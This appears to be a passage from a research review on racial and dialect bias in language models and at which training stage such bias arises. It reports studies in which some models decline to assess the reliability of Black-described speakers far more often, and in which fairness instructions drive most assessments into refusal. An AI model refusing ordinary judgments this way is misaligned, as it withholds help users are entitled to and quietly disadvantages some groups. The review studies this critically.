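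The researchers used each description 30 times in each of ten configurations (a model at a given level of reasoning effort), for 6,600 sessions in English. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The urns, chips and reports were the same in every configuration.

### What a report is worth

Let $p$ be the share of red chips in the red urn and $q$ the participant's reliability. A participant can report red after drawing a red chip and telling the truth, or after drawing a blue chip and misreporting it. The probability of a red report is therefore:

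$$P(\text{red report} \mid \text{red urn}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

$$P(\text{red report} \mid \text{blue urn}) = (1-p)q + p(1-q)$$

By Bayes' rule, the report should shift the log-odds of the red urn by the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

$$\ell(q) = \ln\frac{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}{(1-p)q + p(1-q)}$$

Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red and the participant's reliability is 0.8. The first probability is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 and the second is 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. The report adds ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, to the log odds, which would move a model from even odds to a 62% belief in the red urn. Seeing the chip directly would add 0.85. At a reliability of 0.6, the report still adds 0.16. At 0.5, both probabilities are 0.5, so a model that states this reliability gets no evidence from the report.

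Arnold and colleagues count an answer of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess. At most 1.4% of sessions in any configuration fell between 0.5 and 0.6, where one would expect many answers if 0.5 expressed only strong distrust. The prompt had described 0.5 as "no information", which may have encouraged the answer. When the researchers removed that description, declining became less common, but 11.7% of sessions still gave exactly 0.5. The racial difference remained, at 27% for participants described as Black and 3% for those described as white.

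A model that knows nothing about a stranger might reasonably answer 0.5, treating a true report and a false one as equally likely, especially when the stranger sounds doubtful. We still need to explain why the model gives this answer more often for some strangers than for others.

### How an audit can miss the loss

For a participant with description $m$, let $\pi(m)$ be the share of sessions in which the model declines and $d(m)$ the average reliability it states in the rest. The average over all sessions is:

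$$(1-\pi(m))\,d(m) + \pi(m)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = d(m) - \pi(m)\left(d(m)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The last term is the deficit, the amount of trust a participant loses because the model sometimes declines. The gap in declining was widest for Luna at high reasoning effort:

| | Black-described | White-described |
|---|---|---|
| Share declined | 46% | 9% |
| Trust when assessed | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Deficit | 0.162 | 0.027 |
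| Trust over all sessions | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The deficit is 46% of the distance from 0.85 to 0.5 for Black-described participants and 9% of the distance from 0.81 to 0.5 for white-described participants. (The published deficits come from unrounded figures.) The deficit from declining is therefore 0.135 larger for Black-described participants. In the 70% urns, the average report from Black-described participants would shift the log-odds by roughly 0.31, compared with 0.46 for white-described participants.

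An auditor who dropped the declined sessions, as auditors often do, would compare 0.85 with 0.81 and conclude that Luna slightly favours Black participants. An auditor who averaged all the sessions would find a gap of 0.094 against them, still less than 0.135 because the extra trust in assessed sessions hides part of the loss. For the two male professors, it hid the whole loss. Both averaged 0.77, even though Luna declined 27% of the Black professor's sessions and 10% of the white professor's.

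The higher trust in assessed cases could be misleading if Luna declined to assess the Black-described participants it would have scored low. Arnold and colleagues calculated the most and least favourable possibilities, and the advantage stayed positive, between 0.010 and 0.092.

### Models that show no gap, or the reverse

| Configuration | Declined, Black | Declined, white | Trust when assessed, Black | Trust when assessed, white | Extra loss for Black-described participants |
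|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, low effort | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.075 |
| Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.135 |
| Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.057 |
| Terra, high | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.017 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.017 |
| Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.032 |
| Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0 |
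| Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0 |

Luna is the only model in the table with a clear gap against Black-described participants. Terra declined white-described participants more often, at least at low effort. Haiku declined about three quarters of both groups. It declined "a Black participant" more often than "a white participant" (90% against 70%), but the difference disappeared in the longer descriptions. Opus never declined in 1,320 sessions and trusted Black-described participants slightly more than white-described ones.

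The tenth configuration, Fable 5.1, is a separate case because a safety layer outside the model refused the prompt in 54% of its sessions, before the model could answer. The layer refused 66% of the prompts that described the participant as Black and 41% of those that described the participant as white. The participant's report is lost whether the layer or the model refuses, but the layer's refusals aren't evidence of what the model has learned.

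The figures of 46% and 9% therefore describe one model at one setting. More reasoning widened Luna's gap, as Arnold and colleagues had predicted on the theory that reasoning gives a learned habit more opportunity to affect the answer. But Terra declined slightly less often at high effort than at low, so reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

### Words and groups

Mentioning any trait, even being left-handed, being tall or arriving late, made declining more common. A norm about protected traits can't explain that part of the effect. Luna at high effort declined "Indigenous" more often than any other single word for race or nationality (67%), but mentioned identity in only 3% of its justifications for doing so, compared with 65% for "Black".

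The researchers also ran 2,760 sessions in Spanish on the four OpenAI configurations, adding *afrodescendiente* as a 23rd description. The models never cited race when they declined a participant described as *negro*, the usual translation of "Black", but they cited it in 70% of the cases in which they declined an *afrodescendiente* participant. When they declined an *indígena* participant, they cited identity in 37% of cases. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the models apply the norm to particular words rather than to the groups those words name.

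This conclusion rests on the models' written justifications, which don't reliably predict the scores they give. Luna wrote that it would not adjust for a Black professor's race, gender or profession, noted that it had no independent information about his honesty, and gave him 0.5. Opus noted that it had no track record for a white participant but gave 0.9. The Spanish results show that the models describe *negro* and *afrodescendiente* differently, but not that they decline them for different reasons.

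### Two instructions and a scoring rule

Arnold and colleagues tested two instructions that a developer might try first. In the first, they warned Luna, running at low effort, that the participant's reports "are not always accurate". Trust in the cases it assessed fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, but the share it declined to assess rose from 34% to 72% for Black-described participants and from 13% to 37% for white-described ones, so the gap grew from 21 to 35 points. In the second, they told the model to treat the description as irrelevant and to assess the participant like anyone else. It then declined to assess between 63% and 93% of participants in every group, including those with no description.

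Instructions to be fair have backfired elsewhere too. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions where the right answer depends on a real difference between groups. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to avoid bias, they answered that neither sex was.

What worked better in the urn game was to score the model's trust over twelve rounds with the same participant. If $\hat{q}$ is the reliability the model states, and $t$ is 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one, the score is:

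$$s = 1 - (\hat{q} - t)^2$$

An answer of 0.8 scores 0.96 when the report is true and 0.36 when it is false, which averages 0.84 for a participant who is right 80% of the time. An answer of 0.5 always scores 0.75. A model that never learns which reports were true may therefore do best by giving the safe answer of 0.5. Luna did this when it was scored without feedback, declining 97% to 100% of participants in the first round and staying at 0.5 throughout. Haiku instead declined far fewer people than it had without scoring.

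When the researchers also revealed after each round whether the report had been true, Luna's trust rose from 0.51 to 0.76 for both Black- and white-described participants. They repeated this with four other configurations. By the last rounds, the gap between the two groups was below 0.02 in at least four of the five configurations (four according to the abstract, all five according to the results section). Opus began by trusting the Black-described participant more (0.90 against 0.82), and that gap also closed.

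This shows that the models can learn equally from equal records, but not that the scoring removed a norm, because twelve rounds of evidence would outweigh almost any starting assumption. Luna, Terra and Sonnet reached equality by first declining nearly everyone. The method also needs someone who can check each report and a speaker who makes many of them, whereas a witness or a job applicant is usually heard only once.

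### When privileged speakers do worse

In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) found that language models treated speakers from privileged groups more harshly. They tested five models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Grok 4, by swapping the identities of the people involved in a joke.

In the first task, the models had to write jokes. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write a wealthy person's joke about a poor person 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. In the second task, the models read 400 jokes that mentioned no one's identity and judged whether the speaker's intent was benign, malicious or uncertain. They judged 46.2% of the jokes malicious when an able-bodied person told them to a disabled person, but only 21.4% when the roles were reversed. In a third task, the models wrote the listener's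 reaction, which was colder when the speaker was privileged.

Some of this may be good judgment, since a joke's meaning can depend on who tells it to whom, and Kim and colleagues don't want models to treat every pairing alike. It is harder to defend how the models judged a joke about Chinese people, which they rated malicious 73.1% of the time when a white speaker told it to a Black listener but 44.3% of the time when a Black speaker told it to a white listener.

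The models rarely chose "uncertain", one of the three options. Identity labels therefore led these models to confident judgments, whereas in the urn game a label often led Luna to make no judgment. A rule against judging people by protected traits could explain Luna's behaviour but not the humour results. The humour results look more like the effect of a rule that favours disadvantaged groups, which would also explain why Opus gave extra trust to participants described as Black. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that five of seven models favoured Black job applicants by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, generally without citing race as a reason. Arnold and colleagues suggest that alignment that favours protected groups may overlap with alignment that avoids sensitive topics.

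### Is tuning the cause?

Neither the urn game nor the humour study tested a base model, so neither can show that tuning produced the behaviour. Arnold and colleagues attribute it to alignment partly because the models' justifications sound like statements of policy. But a base model could have learned such statements from the web.

Kim and colleagues included Grok as a model with fewer restrictions. Its refusal rates differed by only 3.8 points between rich and poor speakers, compared with 27.5 to 67.5 points for the other four models, but its judgments of malice were about as uneven as theirs. Safety training may therefore cause the uneven refusals, while the uneven judgments may have another source. However, Grok also differs from the other models in its training data and in many other ways, and the researchers used a different version of it for the second task.

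Comparing models by release date has the same weakness. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 favoured applicants with White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, while every model in the study released in or after July 2024 either showed no significant gap or favoured applicants with Black-sounding names. The study attributes this change to alignment, but models released a year or more apart also differ in their training text, size and design.

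There is good reason to suspect that developers encourage models to withhold judgment. Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. One of these benchmarks, BBQ, includes questions such as which of two people failed to understand a discussion, and the correct answer is "Not enough info" unless the text makes it clear. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 100% when the text gave too little information but only 84.6% when it gave the answer. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 90.9% when the text gave the answer. If most of the additional mistakes were answers of "Not enough info", the model was ignoring evidence much as Luna did.

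Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, propose an explanation that doesn't depend on feedback tuning. They suggest that models replace a hard question about fairness with the easier rule of treating everyone the same. In the urn game, a model would replace the question of how reliable a person is with the question of whether race should count. If its answer is "no", it might then write 0.5. Zhang and colleagues had ten models, including Luna, decide whether a group difference mattered before answering. In 28 of 40 comparisons, the models recognized relevant differences more often with this method than with any other. But many of them decided that differences mattered in nearly every case, although this was true in only half, so the method may simply have pushed them towards treating groups differently. All ten models had already been tuned, so the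 easier rule could itself be a product of tuning.

To find out what feedback tuning contributes, a researcher would have to run the urn game on the same model before and after that step and compare the gaps in declining:

$$\left[\pi_{\text{after}}(B)-\pi_{\text{after}}(W)\right]-\left[\pi_{\text{before}}(B)-\pi_{\text{before}}(W)\right]$$

Here $B$ and $W$ stand for the Black- and white-described participants. Luna's gap at high effort is 37 points. If the gap had already been 35 points before feedback tuning, the tuning would have added only two, and the cause would lie in the fine-tuning data or the base model. Outsiders can't run this test on Luna, but developers can run it on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Comparing these could show where Opus's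 extra trust in Black-described participants comes from.

Comparing a base model with the finished product would not isolate the effect of feedback tuning, because fairness norms can also enter through the fine-tuning data. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, examined 110,295 safety examples in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model. About 5% mentioned race, and some of these contained arguments for equal standing. They also compared ten tuned models with the matching base models. The results support the claim that tuning as a whole makes stated identity matter more in hiring decisions, but they don't separate feedback tuning from fine-tuning. Tuning could plausibly make models decline to assess speakers, but nobody seems to have tested this. Blaming feedback tuning in particular would require still more evidence.

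It is also unclear whether a fairness norm would affect ratings of speech style. A man who gives his alibi in African American English (AAE) mentions no protected trait, and Hofmann and colleagues found that models with favourable overt stereotypes of Black people still had negative covert ones about AAE speakers. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason in *Aligned but Blind*. They found that a tuned Llama 3 was less likely than its base version to treat the word "black" as racial when the context was ambiguous. If dialect doesn't activate the norm either, a model might decline to assess a witness described as Black but underrate one who speaks AAE. Running the urn game with the report itself in AAE would test this.

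## At which training stage the rating gap appears

The explanations differ on when the rating gap should appear. Speech missing from the training text, or prejudice in that text, should already produce a gap in a base model, while raters' norms or a learned fairness norm should produce or widen it during tuning. Testing a model at each stage of training therefore seems like an easy way to choose between the explanations.

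Comparisons so far suggest that social stereotypes form early in a base model's training and that tuning changes them only a little. Some other gaps, such as lower callback rates for older job applicants, mostly appear during tuning. The little evidence on which tuning step introduces them points more often to training on example answers than to training on human feedback. Nobody seems to have published a stage-by-stage comparison of ratings for matched pairs that differ only in speech style.

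### A two-by-two experiment

The ideal experiment would train the same model from scratch on two sets of text, the original one and one with added speech from the group it lacks. Both models would then go through the same tuning, and researchers would measure the rating gap on the same matched pairs before and after. Suppose they found these gaps, in points on a five-point scale:

| | Original data | Data with added speech |
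|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After tuning | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The ordinary model, with the original data and the tuning, has a gap of 0.60. Adding speech cuts that to 0.25, so the data seem to account for 0.35. But in the untuned model, adding the same speech cuts the gap from 0.30 to 0.10, which is only 0.20. Each cause's share depends on which one we remove first:

| Order of removal | Share of the data | Share of tuning | Left over |
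|---|---|---|---|
| Data first, then tuning | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Tuning first, then data | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.10 |

The shares change because the two causes interact. Let $g$ be the gap, with $T$ for tuned, $U$ for untuned, $O$ for the original data and $S$ for the data with added speech. The interaction is:

$$(g_{TO} - g_{TS}) - (g_{UO} - g_{US}) = 0.35 - 0.20 = 0.15$$

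So 0.15 of the gap exists only when the speech is missing from the training data *and* the model has been tuned. Removing either cause eliminates this part, so there is no reason to attribute more of it to one than to the other. Averaging the two orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value, assigns half of the 0.15 to each cause. This split is a reasonable convention rather than a fact about the model. A company that has licensed a base model and can change only the tuning should care about the 0.30 it could remove, not the average of 0.225.

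Neither cause explains the remaining 0.10 of the gap. It might come from prejudice in the training text that the added speech did not dilute, from adding too little speech, or from a flaw in the matched pairs.

The direction of an interaction can depend on whether it is measured in points or as a ratio. In points, tuning adds more to the gap with the original data (0.30) than with the added speech (0.15). As a ratio, tuning has a smaller effect with the original data, where it doubles the gap, than with the added speech, where it multiplies the gap by 2.5. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results. They would also need precise estimates, because the interaction combines the errors of all four gaps. If each gap had an independent standard error of 0.03, the interaction's standard error would be 0.06, and an interaction of 0.15 points would be only 2.5 standard errors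 from zero.

Most real studies include only the left-hand column, an ordinary base model and its tuned version. In the example, researchers with only that column would find that the gap rises from 0.30 to 0.60 and attribute half of the final gap to tuning, though half of that rise would vanish with better data. The "after tuning" row also combines fine-tuning on example answers with feedback tuning, so fully testing the raters' influence would require another row between the two existing ones.

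### Stereotypes form early

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed social stereotypes through the training of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose developers publish checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in a word, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so 50% means no overall preference.

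In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of the base model's training. It then stayed fairly stable through the rest of that training, fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This later stability is more informative than the timing of the rise, because the score rose while the model was acquiring basic language skills, and a model can't favor stereotypes until it can process sentences.

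The researchers also compared small base models from three families with their tuned versions. Tuning strengthened the preference for stereotypes about professions by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but weakened it by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three.

To test whether tuning had changed the mechanism, the researchers scrambled the model's representation of the word that named the group, which disrupted the cue for the stereotype. They then copied in internal activations from an undisturbed run and measured how much of the preference returned. Activations from the base model restored the tuned model's preference about as well as the tuned model's own did, and the tuned model's activations worked about as well in the base model, which suggests that tuning had left the association in place.

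Base models often don't answer questions. When Yahia and colleagues tried a question-answering test, early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer even after seeing five examples. This method avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities of two sentences, which requires no answer, so the base model and the tuned model do exactly the same task.

The disadvantage of this method is that it measures a sentence's probability, not a rating. A tuned model could still assign the "lazy" sentence a higher probability but rate an Italian applicant fairly when an employer asks. Similarly, in Hofmann and colleagues' study, feedback changed GPT-3.5's overt stereotypes but not its covert ones. The sentences also varied the stereotype, not the speech style. The result supports the view that prejudice comes from the training text, but it can't show how much of that prejudice affects ratings.

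### Gaps that show only after tuning

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), an older study, found almost the opposite pattern for dialect. It tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the models had to guess the word themselves.

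The base models did about equally well on American, Nigerian and Indian English, with a difference of around one percentage point. After tuning, the difference reached as much as 17.1 points. Most of it appeared when developers fine-tuned the models on example answers. In one version of Mistral, that step raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian English. The preference tuning that followed had a much smaller effect.

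The base models, however, guessed only about 5% (Llama 2) or 8% (Mistral) of the words. Scores that low leave little room for a gap between dialects to appear. The models may already have handled American English better, without it showing in their scores until fine-tuning taught them to play the game. We therefore can't tell from this study whether tuning created the gap or revealed it. The transcripts also weren't matched pairs, and the models were guessing words, not rating speakers.

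*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) has a milder form of this problem, and uses newer models and a task closer to rating. The researchers gave the base and tuned versions of ten models a job vacancy and two applicants' profiles, and asked which applicant to call back. They changed the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age.

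Tuning lowered the callback rate of older applicants relative to younger ones by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. Black applicants and women gained an average of 1.1 to 1.5 points, but a few models produced much of these gains. Gemma 3's penalty for Black applicants fell from 7.1 points to 0.2, and Granite 4 went from a penalty of 6.5 points to an advantage of 1.0. Without those two models, the average shift for race was close to zero.

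The same tuning can remove one gap and create another. Granite 4 had no age gap as a base model but had a 10-point gap after tuning.

Part of the increase could come from base models choosing applicants more randomly than tuned models do. Measures of how well an applicant's record fitted the job explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' callbacks and 16.5% in the tuned models'. A model that picks half its applicants at random will show only about half of its bias. But this can't fully explain the increase for Granite 4, because its base version penalized Black applicants and so was clearly responding to the profiles. That version may have had no age bias, or it may have had one but not inferred applicants' ages from their graduation dates.

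### A smaller gap by default and a new one on request

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared models with human raters directly. They asked 23 open models to judge how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale. Eleven of the models were base models, each with a matching tuned version. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five answers with the ratings that members of different groups had given the same text. Their measure of agreement is:

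$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|P_k - Q_k\right|$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability the model assigns to answers at or below point $k$, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group's ratings at or below that point. Identical distributions score 1, and moving 40% of the ratings by one point lowers that score by 0.1.

When given no instruction about whose view to take, the base models agreed more with White raters than with Black raters, by 0.089 on average. Tuning raised agreement in general and roughly halved this gap, to 0.047. Base models generally agreed most with the oldest raters, while most tuned models agreed most with the youngest. That would fit an influence from the raters paid to give feedback for tuning, who were mostly under 35 in the case of InstructGPT. However, the age pattern varied by task, and the study has no information on who supplied the feedback.

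The researchers then told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. In the base models, this improved agreement with every group on average. In the tuned models, it improved agreement with White raters, but telling the models to answer as a Black person lowered their agreement with Black raters by 0.033, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Occhipinti and colleagues name instruction tuning as a possible source of this difference.

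Base models also spread probability more evenly across the answers than tuned models do, which can distort the comparison. On a measure of spread where 1 means equal probability for all five answers and 0 means certainty about one, the base models averaged 0.919 and the tuned models 0.274. A nearly even spread overlaps a little with any group's ratings, so a base model's score could improve without the model learning anything about the group. The researchers also checked whether the model's most likely answer matched the group's most common one, which doesn't depend on spread. On this check, the base models still gained from the instruction. The default gap between White and Black raters is less certain, because it shrank in the base models when the researchers corrected for different numbers of raters.

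The base models seem to have captured little of how Black raters differ from other raters, so it would be wrong to conclude that tuning replaced an accurate picture of Black raters with a stereotype. The base models rated texts as too offensive to begin with, and naming a group usually lowered their ratings. This brought them closer to the ratings of people in general, whichever group the prompt named. Black raters scored texts 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling a base model to answer as a Black person raised its rating by only 0.005. The same instruction raised a tuned model's rating by 0.080, which exaggerates the real difference by about half.

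The comparison covers all of tuning, so it can't separate the effects of human feedback from those of example answers. It also concerns whose judgments a model reproduces rather than whom it believes. Still, it complicates the view about raters, because tuning brought the models' default judgments closer to everyone's and narrowed the racial difference.

### The same tuning on different base models

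Another way to separate the stages is to swap the fine-tuning data between two base models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same options are reworded. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

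Each model then had a list of 32 bias scores. The researchers grouped the models by base model and, separately, by fine-tuning data to see which grouping better put similar lists together. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly separate. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. The groups overlapped heavily either way, but the base model mattered more. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

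One of their results shows that comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can be misleading, because a bias that appears after fine-tuning may still depend on the base model. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, where 0 means no bias, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. The direction of the bias therefore depended on the base model, even though the base models showed almost no bias before fine-tuning.

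The same could be true of a rating gap. A base model that rates both versions of King's alibi equally might still carry an association that appears only after it has learned to give ratings. If the gap is absent before tuning, that is therefore weak evidence that the training text didn't contribute to it.

Itzhak and colleagues' experiment has a two-by-two design, but not the ideal one. Every model is tuned on example answers and only the set of answers varies, so the experiment can't show how much of the total bias comes from tuning. It also doesn't include tuning on human feedback. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their training text, and the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model to save computing power. The 32 biases tested include stereotyping but not bias based on speech style.

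### What reward models inherit

If the rating gap grows during feedback tuning, the raters may still not be the cause, because a reward model can inherit preferences from the language model it is built on.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions about the greatest or worst thing ever, much as Yang did with dialect words. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Google's Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models showed the same split before any tuning.

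These reward models had come from different developers, so the researchers then trained their own. They trained one from a Llama model and one from a Gemma model, using the same human preference data and the same method. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and never closed. With a larger dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the difference substantially. A reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

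This is strong evidence that the starting model matters, because nothing else differed between the two reward models. It can't show which one was closer to the raters' real values. It also comes from one-word answers about values, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" may be harder or easier to train away than a preference for standard English. The researchers' own reward models started from tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so some of the preferences they inherited could have come from that earlier tuning. Those preferences also match the base models', however, which makes earlier tuning less likely to be the main source.

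Inheritance could make raters look guilty when they aren't. Suppose a developer builds the reward model from the same model that it later tunes. Let $L_0$ be the log-odds that this model gives a confident answer instead of a hedged one. Suppose the reward model's preference for the confident answer is $h + cL_0$, where $h$ is what it learned from the raters and $cL_0$ is what it kept from the starting model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the best result of feedback tuning has log-odds of:

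$$L^{*} = L_0 + \frac{h + cL_0}{\beta} = L_0\left(1 + \frac{c}{\beta}\right) + \frac{h}{\beta}$$

The starting model's preference affects the result twice, as the starting point for tuning and through the reward. If the raters have no preference, $h$ is zero. With $c$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, the log-odds still double, and a model that gave the confident answer 60% of the time would give it 69% of the time after tuning. Someone comparing the model before and after feedback tuning would see the preference grow and naturally blame the raters. Christian and colleagues did not measure this effect, and it would fade as the reward model was trained on more choices by indifferent raters, because $c$ would fall to zero.

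Mire and colleagues found that some reward models penalize African American English. Training two reward models from different base models on the same preferences, as Christian and colleagues did, would help show whether these penalties come from the base model or the raters.

A bias in a reward model does not always carry over to the model tuned with it. Ryan and colleagues found that the reward model for Starling, a chatbot built on Mistral, rated the United States more favourably than 99.4% of other countries on average. The chatbot did not seem to adopt this preference. Testing only the reward model would therefore have overstated the effect of tuning.

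### Which tuning step matters

OLMo's developers also publish versions saved between tuning steps. Bone and colleagues used these to look for the source of the age gap in hiring. The gap appeared mainly during fine-tuning on example answers, the step that also most improved the model's ability to pick applicants with relevant qualifications. This evidence comes from one family of models, and Bone and colleagues say they can't identify the step from the other nine.

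*Value Drifts* (2025) describes a similar pattern for the positions models take on questions of value. Fine-tuning on examples largely set these positions, and preference tuning on widely used datasets changed them very little. This was because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets expressed similar values, so the model could learn little about values from comparing them. Preference tuning did shift the model's positions when the two answers expressed strongly different values.

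Feedback can have a larger effect when the preference data relate to the trait being studied. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tests how strongly models favour harmless options. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this preference stayed flat through fine-tuning and then jumped at DPO. A sister model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same sequence of steps, but its preference stayed near the base model's level throughout. The Instruct model's preference data ranked an assistant's replies in conversation, while the Think model's data contrasted strong and weak reasoning. We can therefore infer little about a training step's effect from its name unless we also know what the data contained.

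For credibility, this suggests checking how often the chosen and rejected answers differ in speech style or in how they treat a speaker. Zhou and colleagues found that hedges were only slightly more common in rejected answers, which makes a large effect from ordinary preference data seem less likely. But tuning can amplify small preferences, so their counts don't rule out a large effect.

Arcuschin and colleagues made the only comparison here that involves a person's writing style. They tested two models built on the base model Qwen2.5-32B, using 2,500 loan applications. They describe one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as a product of supervised fine-tuning. The other, QwQ-32B, is a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers rewrote applications to make their tone more formal or less formal, then looked for effects that the models did not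 cite in their reasoning.

The supervised model approved formal applications 2.3 percentage points more often. The reported results for the reasoning model include no such effect, but they include a 2.2-point preference for women, which doesn't appear for the supervised model. Since the two models share a base model, the text it was trained on can't by itself explain any real difference between them.

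The difference may not be real, however. For each model, another language model proposed which traits to test, so formal tone may be missing from the reasoning model's results because nobody tested it, or because an effect existed but fell short of a strict threshold for significance. The comparison has no untuned model, so the preference for formality could have been present in the base model and then weakened in QwQ, or it could have arisen during fine-tuning. The comparison also provides no evidence about human raters, because the labels "supervised" and "reasoning" don't identify whose preferences went into the model.

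This last difficulty affects every result that points to fine-tuning, because example answers reflect their writers' norms and many of them come from other models. The fine-tuning data for several of the chatbots in Ryan and colleagues' study included conversations with ChatGPT or answers from GPT-4, both of which had already been tuned on human feedback. If the raters of those models favoured confident standard English, a new model could learn the preference from its example answers and show it before raters had compared any of the new model's own answers.

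Ryan and colleagues' study also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of human feedback in released models. Of the four chatbots they followed, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, while the other three learned from GPT-4's. But Meta never published Llama 2 Chat as it was just before preference tuning, so outsiders can't separate the human raters' effect from that of the example answers. Some developers don't release even the base model, which is why Occhipinti and colleagues had to leave Qwen 3 32B out of their matched pairs.

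Yang leaves controlled tests of where dialect gaps arise to future work. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) describes a method that might speed up such tests. It estimates how a model would behave if one stage's updates had never happened, without retraining it. The method has traced errors in image classification and toxic text detection to particular stages. It requires training details such as the data and learning rates, so it would work best for the few developers who already publish their checkpoints, or for companies examining their own models.

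## What happens when the data, the raters or the reward are changed

If a suspected cause is real, changing it should change the ratings. The explanations predict different results:

| Change | Missing speech | Prejudice in the text | Raters' norms | Fairness norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the group's everyday speech | Gap shrinks as comprehension improves | Gap shrinks only if the new text outweighs the old associations | Little change | Little change |
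| Tune on other people's preferences | Little change | Tuning may hide the association without removing it | Gap moves towards the new raters' norm | Model declines less often if the new raters want a judgment |
| Remove a style penalty from the reward | Misunderstandings remain | Association remains | Gap shrinks | Little change |

Most published experiments can't test these predictions, because they measure how well a model handles dialect or how good its answers are. The exceptions are studies of how models score students' writing, and one attempt to train a model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. None of these measured whether a model believes a speaker. Arnold and colleagues measured this by scoring trust against revealed truth, but they changed the prompts rather than the training.

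### Adding dialect

In 2023, researchers tried to help models read dialect with systems such as TADA and HyperLoRA, which add small trainable components. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) instead added dialect at several stages of training. They first trained three small models on about 20 million more tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. This training lowered all three models' scores on a benchmark that rewrites standard language tasks in African American English (AAE). Qwen3-8B's score fell from 56.1% to 50.3%, then rose to 65.6% after fine-tuning on ordinary example answers. Those answers had no added dialect, so exposure to dialect can't fully explain the gain.

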